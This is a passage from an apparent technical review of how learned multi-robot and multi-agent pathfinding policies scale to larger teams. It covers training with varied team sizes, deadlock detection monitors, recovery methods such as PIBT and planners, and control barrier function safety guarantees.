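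More agents don't always cause many timeouts. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained policies with three agents and two obstacles and tested them with up to 20 agents in the same 10 × 10 metre arena. With random starts and goals, there were no collisions with up to eight agents. With 20, collisions occurred in 3.3 percent of episodes, and over 99 percent of agents reached their goals. If each agent had a 99 percent chance of arriving, independent of the others, all 20 would arrive in only 82 percent of episodes. Random goals also leave more room between agents that have stopped at their goals than a shared goal area does.

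A safety filter can also fail to keep agents a safe distance apart. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three aircraft. Any two of them could avoid each other, but the first can't avoid both of the others at once. The researchers trained systems with four simulated drones and tested them with eight in 25 episodes. One system, with a standard barrier filter, brought 93 percent of drones to their goals and had drones too close together in 8.8 percent of the recorded data. The researchers' own system brought every drone to its goal, and no drones came too close together. Its policy had learned to avoid situations in which several drones come close at once, so the filter faced fewer conflicts it couldn't resolve.

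Training with the filter can also reduce delays. Choi and colleagues flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. A policy trained with the filter finished in 12.95 seconds. When the policy had been trained without it, the filter kept a drone away from the others at the first waypoint, so the drone missed the waypoint and had to come round again. That flight took 25.29 seconds and would have counted as a timeout under a 20-second limit.

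### When a timeout is a hazard

In a warehouse, a timeout is often only a nuisance. A stationary robot uses little energy and can deliver its shelf a few minutes late. The jam may clear by itself as robots that have finished leave their goals for new tasks. If the robots are deadlocked, though, someone may have to walk onto the floor to free them.

Some aircraft can't stop in the air to wait. The air taxis that Choi and colleagues simulated must fly at 30 metres per second or more to stay up, and can turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second. To wait, they have to fly in circles at least 600 metres across, each taking just over a minute. In a simulation of eight air taxis merging into one corridor, the average travel time was 676 seconds with a policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for conflicts, and 451 seconds with one trained with both. If each aircraft had enough energy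 for ten minutes, a flight of average length would run out of power before arriving under the first policy but not under the second. Hovering drones can stop in the air, but they drain their batteries while they wait.

Robots held back from a crowded goal area could also block a fire exit, and a filter that checks only distances would classify them as safe. An engineer could add a rule against stopping in the exit, but the filter might then have no permitted action for a robot in the doorway with others parked on both sides. Stopping would break the new rule, and moving would bring the robot too close to the others.

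## When training on small teams carries over to larger ones

Learned systems don't always get worse when a team grows. In *Deep-Unfolded Coordination*, Kuperman, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a planning system with 15 simulated cars in a field of obstacles and then ran it with 60. Its plans scored almost exactly the same per car on a measure combining distance from the target and control effort. But when they trained the system with eight cars at a road intersection and ran it with 16, its worst safety violation more than tripled. The contrast suggests that small-team training carries over only when each agent's local situation in the larger team stays like those in training.

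### Obstacle fields and intersections

The system learns less than a coordination policy does. A conventional optimizer plans the vehicles' trajectories in 30 rounds, each with three steps:

1. It plans a route for each vehicle separately, based on the vehicle's own goal and the way it can move.
2. It computes a second version of the routes, in which all vehicles keep a safe distance from obstacles and from each other.
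3. It records how far the two versions still disagree and uses this to pull them closer together in the next round.

The strength of the pull depends on a set of weights, which engineers usually tune by hand. If the weights are too high, the routes barely change from one round to the next. Kuperman and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust the weights after every round. However many vehicles there are, the network sets each weight from 14 numbers: three describe one vehicle at one moment of its route, one gives the average constraint violation across the team, and ten encode the round.

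The researchers enlarged the obstacle fields by adding rows of vehicles 5 metres apart and extending the field with more obstacles, so most vehicles' surroundings stayed similar. At the intersection, the roads stayed 10 metres wide, so more cars had to cross the same space. The table compares learned weights with hand-tuned ones after 30 rounds, averaged over 20 test problems. The smallest team in each task is the one used in training.

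| Task | Vehicles | Cost, as a share of hand-tuned | Worst violation, learned | Worst violation, hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, obstacle field | 15 | 28% | 0.073 | 0.395 |
| | 30 | 28% | 0.100 | 0.417 |
| | 60 | 28% | 0.125 | 0.515 |
| Quadrotors, obstacle field | 10 | 51% | 0.061 | 0.158 |
| | 20 | 53% | 0.083 | 0.185 |
| | 40 | 53% | 0.144 | 0.213 |
| | 80 | 53% | 0.279 | 0.389 |
| Cars, intersection | 8 | 35% | 0.081 | 0.100 |
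| | 12 | 38% | 0.092 | 0.152 |
| | 16 | 40% | 0.293 | 0.314 |

In the obstacle fields, the learned weights kept nearly all of their cost advantage even with eight times as many quadrotors, but at the intersection the advantage shrank. The difference is clearer in the safety figures, where doubling the team from its training size multiplied the worst violation by 1.4 in both obstacle fields and by 3.6 at the intersection. Some increase is normal, because a larger team has more vehicles that could commit the worst violation. The hand-tuned optimizer's violation also tripled at the intersection, so the task became harder. But the learned weights' violation there went from 19 percent below the optimizer's to 7 percent below.

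Even in the obstacle fields, a car's surroundings were not exactly the same in larger teams. The optimizer keeps each car clear of the others in its own row and in the four rows on each side. That means 14 other cars in a team of 15, and 26 for a car in the middle of a team of 30 or more. The farthest of those rows are 20 metres away, though, and probably matter little.

The learned weights also reached a given cost faster than the hand-tuned weights, by six to nine times at the training sizes and 31 times with 80 quadrotors. The larger speed-up may come from the hand-tuned optimizer slowing down rather than the learned weights working better at that size, because Kuperman and colleagues timed how long the hand-tuned optimizer took to get within 5 percent of the same cost. Their text gives a fivefold speed-up for the intersection, but their table lists a 23-fold speed-up for 16 cars.

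The optimizer coordinates the team using all of its routes. A robot that relies on its own sensors has no such optimizer, so these results illustrate the condition better than they predict how a warehouse policy would perform.

### What has to stay the same

For a learned coordination policy, the condition has two parts. Let P_N(o) be how often an agent in a team of N receives the observation o, and let a*_N(o) be the best action when it does. Training should carry over to a team of N if

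P_N(o) ≈ P_train(o) and a*_N(o) ≈ a*_train(o)

for the observations that agents commonly receive. The first part concerns the policy's input, and the second concerns the correct response to it.

Adding robots to the same hall usually breaks the first part, since each robot then has more neighbours at closer range. Adding cars to an intersection can also break the second part. Suppose a car sees one other car approaching from the right. If nobody else is around, going first may be best. If five more cars are queuing behind the other car, just out of view, waiting may be better. The observation is the same in both cases, so a policy trained only on the first case will choose wrongly in the second.

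Meeting both parts keeps each agent about as reliable as before, but the team success rate can still fall.

### Twenty drones collecting sensor data

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026) trained a policy with one to eight simulated drones and tested it with up to 20. The drones collect data from up to 36 ground sensors by flying within 20 metres of each one. A mission ends when the drones have reached every sensor, or after 500 seconds. Each drone observes the 12 nearest sensors that still hold data and the seven nearest drones.

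| Drones | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion time (seconds) | 118.8 | 148.9 | 37.9 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 15.5 |

Teams larger than any used in training finished faster on average than teams of any size within the training range. Two-drone teams, well inside that range, were the slowest. Each failed mission counts as 500 seconds in the average, so a modest number of failures could explain why two drones took longer than one.

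Adding drones causes unusually few problems in this task because the number of sensors doesn't depend on the number of drones. Each extra drone takes over part of the work and shortens the distance to the next sensor. The reward also doesn't penalize collisions, so the drones don't need to avoid one another. In a warehouse, by contrast, each extra robot usually adds another delivery to make and takes up room in the aisles.

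A larger team can finish missions faster without coordinating well. Eight drones took 24.6 seconds per mission, or about 197 drone-seconds in total, while 20 drones used 310 drone-seconds. Some of that increase is unavoidable because a drone still has to reach the farthest sensor. A policy trained with 20 drones might have finished sooner, but Lamenza and colleagues didn't train one.

They suggest that the limit of seven neighbours may explain the good results, because it keeps the input the same length in larger teams, but the limit mattered less than this in their own test. When each of the 20 drones could observe all 19 others, the average time fell slightly, from 15.5 to 15.1 seconds. When each drone observed only its nearest neighbour, the time rose to 16.4 seconds. Softmax attention can dilute the weight on an important neighbour among 19, but these drones need so little information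 about each other that dilution can't do much harm. It could do more harm to a policy for avoiding collisions.

### A million agents on an empty map

MAPF-GPT is a path-finding network trained on a billion examples to imitate LaCAM*, a version of the LaCAM planner that improves its paths when given more time. Each agent sees an 11 × 11-cell window. Because the network learned only from the planner's paths, its training didn't include recovering from its own mistakes. One bad move can lead to an arrangement that the planner would never have produced, which makes the next move more likely to be bad too.

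Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, collected training examples from such arrangements. Their system, MAPF-GPT-DDG, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the policy with 32 agents on a new map, usually a maze.
2. Take the agents' positions every 16 steps and give LaCAM* two seconds to solve the rest of the task from there.
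3. Find the 16-step stretch over which the cost of these solutions rises most. A rise of more than 3 suggests that the policy made a mistake.
4. Give LaCAM* ten seconds to find a better solution from the start of that stretch, and save the first 32 steps as training examples.

Each hard case yields 1,024 examples, one per agent per step. After every 400 or so hard cases, the network trains on a mix of one quarter new examples and three quarters original ones, to preserve what it learned earlier.

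The number of saved steps matters. An older technique called DAgger also asks the planner for corrections but saves only the first action. In mazes with 32 to 64 agents, it did worse than continuing the original training. Andreychuk and colleagues think this is because stuck agents need a sequence of correct moves to get free. That makes sense, since a robot in a single-lane aisle gains nothing from backing up one cell if it then drives forward again.

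MAPF-GPT-DDG was fine-tuned with 32 agents, but it also outperformed the original MAPF-GPT in much larger teams. Andreychuk and colleagues tested it on the POGEMA benchmark with up to 64 agents in mazes, 192 in the warehouse and 256 on city maps. With 2 million parameters, it succeeded more often than an 85-million-parameter version of MAPF-GPT in mazes and the warehouse, and about equally often on random and city maps. SCRIMP, whose agents communicate, still had the best results in the warehouse. The researchers published the success rates for each number of agents only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the exact rate of decline.

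They also ran the policy with up to 1,048,576 agents on an empty map of 2,048 × 2,048 cells, with each goal at most 64 cells from its agent's starting position. That is far more agents than in the tests of the barrier-function policies, which used over 1,000.

| Agents | Share of cells occupied | Agents that reached their goals | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.2% | 100% | 89 |
| 131,072 | 3% | 100% | 92 |
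| 524,288 | 12.5% | 100% | 128 |
| 1,048,576 | 25% | 99.9% | 512 |

In the largest run, about a thousand of the million agents, or 0.1 percent, did not reach their goals, so the team as a whole failed. A per-agent success rate of 99.9 percent would be excellent for eight robots. If they failed independently, all eight would arrive in 99 percent of episodes. For all million agents to have an even chance of arriving, each could fail only about once in 1.5 million trips.

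The run does measure computing time well. Each decision took about 163 microseconds per agent at every team size, so the total time grew in proportion to the number of agents. The largest run took about 24 hours.

This result is much weaker evidence about coordination in a building. The map had no aisles or doorways, and trips were so short that an agent near one edge never interacted with agents near the opposite edge. The map was in effect about a thousand scenes of 64 × 64 cells side by side, which is why team size alone hurt performance so little.

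The one failure also fits the local-similarity condition. An agent has about 15 others in its window on average when there are half a million agents, and about 30 when there are a million. If the fine-tuning maps were the same size as the benchmark's mazes, the average there was about 8 to 13, so the agents that got stuck were in denser traffic than was usual in fine-tuning. This is only one run, though, and crowding makes the task harder for any method.

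### Carrying a table together

In *TeamHOI* (Lionar and Lee, 2026), extra agents can make the task easier. Simulated humanoids walk up to a table, spread out around it, lift it and carry it to a target. Lionar and Lee trained one policy with teams of two to eight. Each agent uses attention to take in the positions of all its teammates. They compared this policy with three others, each trained with a single team size. The results table gives the percentage of 10,000 episodes in which the team delivered the table.

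| Policy | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 2 to 8 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Comparison, trained with 2 | 97.5 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Comparison, trained with 4 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 61.5 |
| Comparison, trained with 8 | 29.4 | 52.4 | 42.2 |

The gap in the last column isn't due to varied team sizes alone, because the comparison policies also use a different method, in which agents have no information about their teammates and go to assigned places at the table. A fair test of varied team sizes would compare Lionar and Lee's method with the same method trained on a single team size.

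Training with the intended number of agents isn't always best. Among the comparison policies, the one trained with four agents succeeded more often in eight-agent tests than the one trained with eight. Learning with eight agents was apparently so hard that matching the test team size didn't make up for it.

With a table five times as heavy, Lionar and Lee's policy succeeded in 3.5 percent of episodes with four agents and 81.1 percent with eight, because four could barely lift it. They also report that the policy generalised to 16 agents without further training, though 16 agents have less room. At a round table 2 metres across, each has about 39 centimetres of edge, compared with 79 for each of eight. The lighter load per agent may make up for some of the crowding.

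### Adding agents or removing them

Findings differ on whether policies transfer better to larger or smaller teams. Li, Qiu and Zhao (2026), in *Multi-agent rendezvous in fluid flows via reinforcement learning*, studied two to four agents that try to meet while vortices carry them around. Policies trained with more agents and tested with fewer did better than those trained with fewer and tested with more. In an earlier study by Lamenza and colleagues, on drones that collect data, policies trained with large teams did poorly with fewer drones, whereas policies trained with small teams still worked in larger ones, though they took longer than they should have.

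Both results make sense if transfer is easier in the direction where training already covers the new situations. In the rendezvous task, the network averages its information about the other agents, so two partners in the same place produce the same input as one partner there. Training with three agents therefore includes inputs like those in a team of two, especially late in an episode, when agents have drawn close together. But an agent trained with one partner has never had to choose between two partners in different directions.

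In data collection, the small team faces situations that the large one doesn't. A drone in a team of eight usually has a sensor nearby and rarely needs to cross the whole area. A drone on its own has to visit every sensor. It also has no neighbours, which never happens at the start of an eight-drone mission.

Another experiment by Lamenza and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained one policy with exactly five drones and another with one to eight. Both started the test with five drones, and each drone could drop out permanently at every step. As dropouts became more likely, the first policy's success rate fell sharply while the second's stayed high. At the highest setting, only one drone remained after the first step. The result is useful for an operator worried about flat batteries, but the test only covered shrinking teams, so it can't show that varied training would help when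 a team grows from five to ten.

On the carrying task, the policy trained with four agents did far better with two than with eight. But the policy trained with eight did worst with two, and it was unreliable even with eight.

The studies also measure success differently. The rendezvous results are relative to a simple rule that steers towards the centre of the group, and that rule does worse as the group grows. Lamenza and colleagues measured completion time. The rendezvous agents are points that can't collide, and each can observe all the others. For a warehouse, where extra robots take up space, neither study justifies assuming that policies transfer more easily to larger teams than to smaller ones.

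### Training for a larger team

The most direct remedy is to train with several team sizes, including the largest one planned, though this requires more simulation. For collision avoidance, the best evidence is still the comparison by Everett and colleagues, in which ten agents collided far less often when training had included teams of up to ten.

The engineer also has to decide how often to use each size. When all agents share one policy, a step with eight drones produces eight training examples and a step with one drone produces one. If each size from one to eight is equally likely, and episodes are equally long, teams of eight supply 22 percent of the examples and single drones less than 3 percent. Lamenza and colleagues corrected for this by choosing a team of N with probability

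P(N) = 1/(N × Z), where Z = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 ≈ 2.72.

About 37 percent of episodes then have one drone and 5 percent have eight. If episodes were equally long, every team size would supply an eighth of the examples. Later in training, however, larger teams finished sooner, so the smallest teams supplied more than their share. The success rate was 3 percentage points higher on average than when all sizes were equally likely, and 9.7 points higher for a single drone. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference may be luck.

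The rule also saves computing time, because the average training team falls from 4.5 drones to 2.9. It may suit warehouse robots less well, because it gives every team size equal weight, but crowds are probably harder for robots than empty aisles. Only one episode in 22 would have all eight robots. An engineer could choose larger teams more often if the policy fails with them. Lionar and Lee instead balanced team sizes by scaling the learning signal separately for each size.

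A curriculum starts with small teams and adds agents in stages. Lamenza and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Long and colleagues that combines several sets of trained agents at each stage, trains them further, and keeps those that adapt best to the larger team. In large teams, it did better than training from scratch, and Long and colleagues also ran the trained agents in teams twice as large as those used in training. This approach can help when a large team fails too often at first to learn anything. But it requires training several sets of agents at every stage, and the final stage still needs a large team.

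Varying the density takes less computation, because a small team in a small space can reproduce some of the conditions in a crowd. In the 400 m² hall with a 5-metre sensing radius, each of eight robots has 1.4 neighbours on average. Four robots would have the same average in a hall of 171 m², ignoring the walls. But a robot in a team of four can't have four neighbours, while a robot in a team of eight does about 3 percent of the time. Five robots in 229 m² would also average 1.4 neighbours, and each would have four about 1 percent of the time. So besides matching the average density, the training team has to be large enough to produce the rarer situations, including the rings and three-way conflicts that cause deadlocks and collisions.

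Success on larger layouts can also depend on which maps are used in training. In Müller's experiments, adding miniature conflict maps lowered it, while adding a second full-size warehouse raised it. A small map can have the right number of neighbours but lack long single-lane aisles. None of the five studies here compares varying density with varying team size for the same amount of training, so the best mixture is unknown.

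MAPF-GPT-DDG collects cases that the policy handles badly and trains it further on them. This requires a planner that can solve those cases and a lot of computation, since fine-tuning took 77 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Andreychuk and colleagues kept the team at 32 agents throughout, so the method could find only the mistakes that 32 agents make. Running the same search with the larger team would find that team's mistakes, as long as the planner could still solve the cases in time.

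## Detecting a failing team during operation and intervening

Training with larger teams makes jams rarer but doesn't rule them out. A working warehouse has no time limit that ends a jam, so the robots stay stuck until a person or a monitor detects it. A monitor is software that checks the running team and raises an alarm, which can trigger a response such as making one robot back up or keeping others out of an aisle.

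### Progress monitors

The simplest monitor checks whether a robot is getting closer to its goal. Its input is the remaining distance d, and it raises an alarm if

d(t − w) − d(t) < ε

The rule raises an alarm when a robot's distance to its goal, d, has fallen by less than a small amount ε over the last w seconds. It's better to measure d along the aisles, because a robot driving around a shelf may briefly get farther from its goal in straight-line distance. The rule catches deadlocks and most livelocks, but it doesn't identify the cause, since a robot in a slow queue sets off the same alarm as one stuck in a ring of robots blocking each other.

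Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, combined three checks for robots that follow a list of waypoints. Any one of them raises the alarm:

- The robot is slow on average, and at least one neighbour is also slow and isn't moving towards its own next waypoint.
- The robot hasn't reached its next waypoint within a set time.
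- The robot and a neighbour are each other's most imminent collision risk, and they are about to collide or pass very close.

The first check does not trigger when a robot stops alone at a workstation. This check misses livelocks, but the second detects them. The third can trigger before any robot stops, but it may also trigger when two robots would have passed each other safely. A robot with a map can measure its own progress without help, but it needs a radio message to know where its neighbour is heading.

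A monitor can also look for repeated arrangements of the team. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) stored every arrangement that occurred during a run. If the next joint move would recreate an earlier arrangement, the system forbids one agent's move and chooses again. On 1,600 tasks with 32 to 8,000 agents, this raised the number solved by Jain and colleagues' hypergraph policy from 1,556 to 1,576. It made almost no difference to DMM, Vyaltsev and colleagues' own policy, which already solved nearly all of the tasks.

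This rule needs the position of every agent, which a decentralised team doesn't have. It also becomes less sensitive as the team grows. If two robots shuffle back and forth in a corner while a hundred others drive past, the arrangement of the whole team almost never repeats, so the rule rarely detects the two that are stuck.

### How long to wait before raising an alarm

A short window flags robots that are only giving way, while a long one delays the detection of real deadlocks. Suppose each robot gives way 30 times an hour and the waits follow an exponential distribution with an average of m seconds, so that short waits are common and long ones rare. A wait then outlasts a window of w seconds with probability e^(−w/m). The table uses an assumed average wait of 4 seconds for a team of 8 robots and 6 seconds for a team of 16.

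| Window | False alarms per hour, 8 robots | False alarms per hour, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 88 | 246 |
| 12 seconds | 12 | 65 |
| 20 seconds | 1.6 | 17 |

A detection window that suits a small team can produce ten times as many false alarms when the team doubles. The right window also depends on the response, since an unnecessary sidestep by a robot is much less disruptive than sending a person onto the floor. Wang and colleagues limit repeated alarms by ignoring new ones from the same robot for a set time.

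### Finding out who waits for whom

A wait-for graph has a point for each robot and an arrow from each blocked robot to the robot in its way. If the arrows form a cycle, each robot in the cycle is waiting for the next. According to Wang and colleagues, Ko-Hsin Cindy Wang and Adi Botea defined deadlocks in path-finding this way in 2008.

Suppose two roads cross, each with one lane in each direction, and the robots keep right. The crossing is a 2 × 2 block of cells, and four robots have just entered it:

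| Robot | Direction | Current cell | Next cell | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | South-west | South-east | B |
| B | North | South-east | North-east | C |
| C | West | North-east | North-west | D |
| D | South | North-west | South-west | A |

The monitor starts at A and follows the arrows to B, C, D and back to A, so it reports a deadlock of four robots. Before D entered, C's next cell was free, so the arrows from A ended at C. That was an ordinary queue, which C could clear by driving on. If a fifth robot now stops behind A, it has an arrow to A but isn't part of the cycle. A progress monitor would eventually flag all five robots, whereas the graph immediately shows which four have to move.

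The robots can find the cycle without a central computer if they have radio. A sends B a message containing its own name, and each robot passes the message on to the robot it's waiting for. If the message comes back to A, there is a cycle.

Drawing the arrows is harder with a learned policy, because the network outputs an action but no route. If D's policy chooses to wait, its output doesn't include the cell that D needs. The monitor could assume D needs the next cell on its shortest path, but then a robot that could take a detour might look stuck.

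The graph also misses livelocks, because moving robots aren't waiting for other robots. It shows no cycle when a robot waits behind another that is parked at its own goal, because the parked robot isn't waiting. Parked robots probably caused the timeouts with the laser-based filter, so the monitor should also flag any chain of arrows that ends at a parked robot.

### Warning before anything has failed

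A neighbour-count alarm can warn while the robots are still moving. The engineer logs each robot's neighbour count and local density during training, then sets a limit that the robots rarely exceeded. In operation, the alarm goes off when a robot exceeds that limit.

In the 400 m² hall, a robot trained in a team of four would trigger a warning whenever it had four or more neighbours, which occasionally happens in a team of eight. Having three neighbours also becomes much more common, so it makes sense to compare how often each neighbour count occurs with its frequency in training, as well as comparing the maximum. Each robot can count its own neighbours, so this monitor needs no global information.

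However, an unfamiliar neighbour count doesn't necessarily lead to failure. Four parked robots nearby may be harmless, while two robots that meet head-on in an empty aisle can deadlock even though each has only one neighbour.

The large tests of DMM show why density can be a more useful warning sign than team size. Vyaltsev and colleagues fine-tuned DMM with 32 agents on maps only 9 to 13 cells wide. On the maps with randomly placed obstacles, the agents would have filled roughly 24 to 49 percent of the free cells. The test mazes held between 131,072 and 1,048,576 agents, but these filled only 3 to 28 percent of the free cells. An alarm based on team size would have gone off in all 16 test runs, even though every agent reached its goal. An alarm based on average density would not have gone off, but one based on local density might have, because traffic bunched up in the centre.

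The monitor could instead use the policy's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible actions, or an out-of-distribution score, which measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. None of the studies discussed here tests whether either score predicts failure as agents are added. Such a test should compare failed and successful episodes with the same number of agents. Otherwise, a score that simply rises with team size would appear to predict failure.

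Uncertainty can also be high in situations seen in training. Vyaltsev and colleagues trained several policies on a single task, in which two agents swap places through a narrow corridor with one side cell. At the point where either could go first, three existing methods gave each agent roughly even odds of going or waiting, so about half the sampled pairs of actions were a collision or a mutual wait. *PRIMAL3* (2026) also describes uncertainty as most harmful when coordination requires agents to commit. In an unfamiliar crowd, a network may instead be confident and wrong.

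### Yielding at random or by priority

The simplest response to an alarm is to make the agents move at random. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMDR*, describe an earlier method, RDE, that does this when it detects a deadlock from agents' past actions. They argue that random moves often aren't enough, because several agents may depend on one another's moves.

Priorities can coordinate those moves, as in priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), the planning rule behind the priority filter that Veerapaneni and colleagues tested. If A has the highest priority at the crossing, it reserves the south-east cell. B occupies that cell, so it inherits A's priority and reserves the north-east cell. C then reserves the north-west cell, and D takes the south-west cell that A is leaving. All four move at once. PIBT runs at every step, so it works without an alarm.

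Several recent systems pass a learned policy's preferred moves to PIBT. With PIBT, the larger version of DMM solved 1,598 of the 1,600 tasks, although it trained with at most 32 agents. LG-LaCAM, a conventional search planner, solved 1,569 with a limit of ten minutes per task. In the mazes with a million agents, PIBT alone left about 11 percent of agents short of their goals, while PIBT with DMM left none. The learned policy helped here, but in Veerapaneni and colleagues' test with 200 agents, the priority rule did better without one. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) found that adding PIBT can substantially change how learned methods compare, so researchers should report results with and without it.

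PIBT has limits too, and one is that it makes the system centralised, as Vyaltsev and colleagues acknowledge. *PRIMAL3* notes that agents can avoid collisions without making coordinated progress, and recommends tracking priorities from one step to the next. The basic rule also assumes that a robot can always stay where it is, but a moving warehouse vehicle can't stop instantly. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) therefore has PIBT reserve several steps at a time and replaces "stay" with the shortest path to a stop. *GAMBIT* (2026) checks stopping paths for robots that move continuously, and during training it penalises the learned policy when PIBT overrides the policy's actions.

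DMM can also reduce conflicts before PIBT acts. Agents broadcast their intended actions and revise them over four rounds of messages with their neighbours. In the corridor test, this raised the share of compatible action pairs from about 50 to 94.8 percent, and using 12 rounds raised it to 99.9 percent.

### A language model that assigns priorities

LLMDR adds a language model and PIBT to an existing learned policy. It works in four steps:

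1. It simulates the policy 16 steps ahead.
2. It gives the language model the goals and the first four positions of agents that don't arrive in the simulation, and of those nearby. The model picks out agents that stand still or wander, and groups those within two cells of each other.
3. The model chooses a strategy for each group. With "leader", the agent farthest from its goal goes first and the others try to stay put. With "radiation", meant for groups already near their goals, all the agents move away from the centre of the group.
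4. PIBT turns these priorities into collision-free moves for 16 steps, and the process starts again.

If the model finds no deadlock, the agents carry out the simulated moves. Seo and colleagues tested LLMDR with three learned policies on 300 tasks for each team size. The table shows team success rates in the warehouse, first without LLMDR and then with it.

| Agents | DHC | DCC | EPH, simplified |
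|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| 8 | 91% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 95% → 99% |
| 16 | 74% → 98% | 90% → 96% | 81% → 96% |
| 32 | 28% → 94% | 58% → 93% | 52% → 90% |
| 64 | 1% → 83% | 14% → 74% | 6% → 68% |

If DHC agents had failed independently and been as reliable as in the team of four, 85 percent of tasks with 64 agents would have succeeded. With DHC alone, 1 percent succeeded, and adding LLMDR raised this to 83 percent. LLMDR therefore removed most of the decline beyond what team size alone would cause.

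The language model may account for little of the improvement. Seo and colleagues didn't compare LLMDR with PIBT alone, or with a few lines of code that flag agents standing still. The priority filter that Veerapaneni and colleagues tested also greatly raised success with 100 agents, without a language model. The choice of language model made little difference to success in the warehouse. With DCC and 64 agents, LLMDR succeeded in 71 percent of 100 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and 74 percent with the more capable GPT-4o, a difference that chance could easily explain.

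Seo and colleagues also tried detection windows of two, four and eight steps and got success rates of 71, 74 and 73 percent. They take this as a sign that most deadlocked agents were standing still, but such small differences are weak evidence. Jain and colleagues studied crowded rooms, where far more of the stuck agents moved back and forth than stood still.

LLMDR also needs the positions and goals of the whole team, and Seo and colleagues say the computation needed to run the language model limits its use in real time. Atasever, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Offline RL and LLM Collaboration*, let GPT-4o choose the moves itself for five steps after some agents' goals changed. With 64 agents, success rates changed by −4 to +4 percentage points. That test didn't single out jams, so it isn't a direct comparison.

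### Handing the jam to a planner

A conventional planner may be too slow for a whole fleet but fast enough for a few stuck robots. When one of Wang and colleagues' three checks flags a robot, their system cuts out a small grid around that robot and its neighbours. The Push-and-Rotate planner then finds an order in which they can get past each other. These robots follow the planned routes using the same learned policy as before, while the rest of the team continues as usual.

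They tested this at a doorway and in a 5-metre corridor, with robots swapping sides. The table gives the team success rates.

| Robots | Doorway, policy alone | Doorway, with planner | Corridor, policy alone | Corridor, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6% | 100% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 98.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 39.3% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |

The paper reports 100 trials for each result, but 100 trials can't produce the 15.63 percent in the first cell. Five successes in 32 trials would fit. The number of trials is therefore unclear, although the improvement is far too large to be chance.

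Push-and-Rotate is guaranteed to find a solution when one exists only if each connected part of the grid has at least two free cells. The full 2 × 2 crossing has none, so the cut-out has to include some of the surrounding road. In a larger team, the same cut-out contains more neighbouring agents and fewer free cells, so the guarantee may not cover the worst jams. The proof that the jam clears also depends on the learned policy following the planned routes.

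### Separate deadlock controllers

A deadlock controller temporarily replaces a robot's goal-seeking behaviour with a simple manoeuvre. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) used one with three wheeled robots that drove at a constant speed under a learned safety filter. The robots couldn't stop and wait, so a deadlock probably meant that two drove side by side, each blocking the other's turn towards its goal. The monitor declared a deadlock if two robots kept similar headings for 100 time steps (one second). Both then turned away from each other for another 100 steps, while the safety filter still checked their actions.

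Two robots with goals in the same direction would also set off this alarm. False alarms would probably become more common in larger teams, because three robots form three pairs to check and eight form 28. In a crowd, turning away from one robot can mean turning towards another. Kim and colleagues didn't test larger teams or report results without the deadlock check, so its benefit is unknown.

Kim and colleagues added the check because deadlocked robots eventually entered conditions the filter had not been trained for, and then collided. Even with the check, the filter's most aggressive setting led to 1.8 collisions per minute, only 0.8 of which happened in conditions it had been trained for. They leave the handling of unfamiliar situations to future work.

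A controller can also act before robots get stuck. *LIVEPOINT* checks for a potential deadlock before every move and changes a robot's speed only if it finds one. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) computes a deadlock indicator for each robot and uses it to turn a deadlock-avoidance controller on and off. It combines this controller with the one that moves the robot toward its goal, which makes the robots' movements smoother.

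### Refusing entry to more robots

Some deadlocks can form only when enough robots are present. The four robots at the crossing jammed because they filled all its cells. If the system admits at most three at a time and the exits stay clear, at least one robot can always move.

*Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. Each robot plans its own path and sends it to a central computer. If paths conflict, the computer lets one robot proceed and tells the others to stop outside the area of conflict. In simulation, this reduced deadlocks and increased the share of robots that reached their goals. Gupta and colleagues also tested the method on two four-legged robots and, separately, on small wheeled ones.

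Entry limits work best before a jam has formed, so a neighbour-count alarm is a natural trigger for them. Once four robots have deadlocked at a crossing, closing it stops more from joining but doesn't free those four. The robots outside also need somewhere to wait, because a queue that reaches back to the previous crossing can block that one too.

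## Mathematical safety guarantees for any number of agents

A mathematical proof could rule out collisions for every team size in advance, whereas tests cover only the sizes an engineer tries, and a monitor reacts only to the team currently operating. Such proofs exist, but they depend on a condition that training doesn't ensure.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h is zero or more in a safe region. The filter that Grover and colleagues studied limits how fast h may fall, and the general form of that barrier condition is

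ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here x is the state, u is the control input, such as an acceleration, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. If a system starts at h(0) ≥ 0 and always meets the condition, then

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

so h never drops below zero.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other, h is the distance left before they reach their safety distance, and α is 1 per second. They may close the gap at up to 0.4 metres per second when 0.4 metres are left, but at no more than 0.1 metres per second when 0.1 metres are left.

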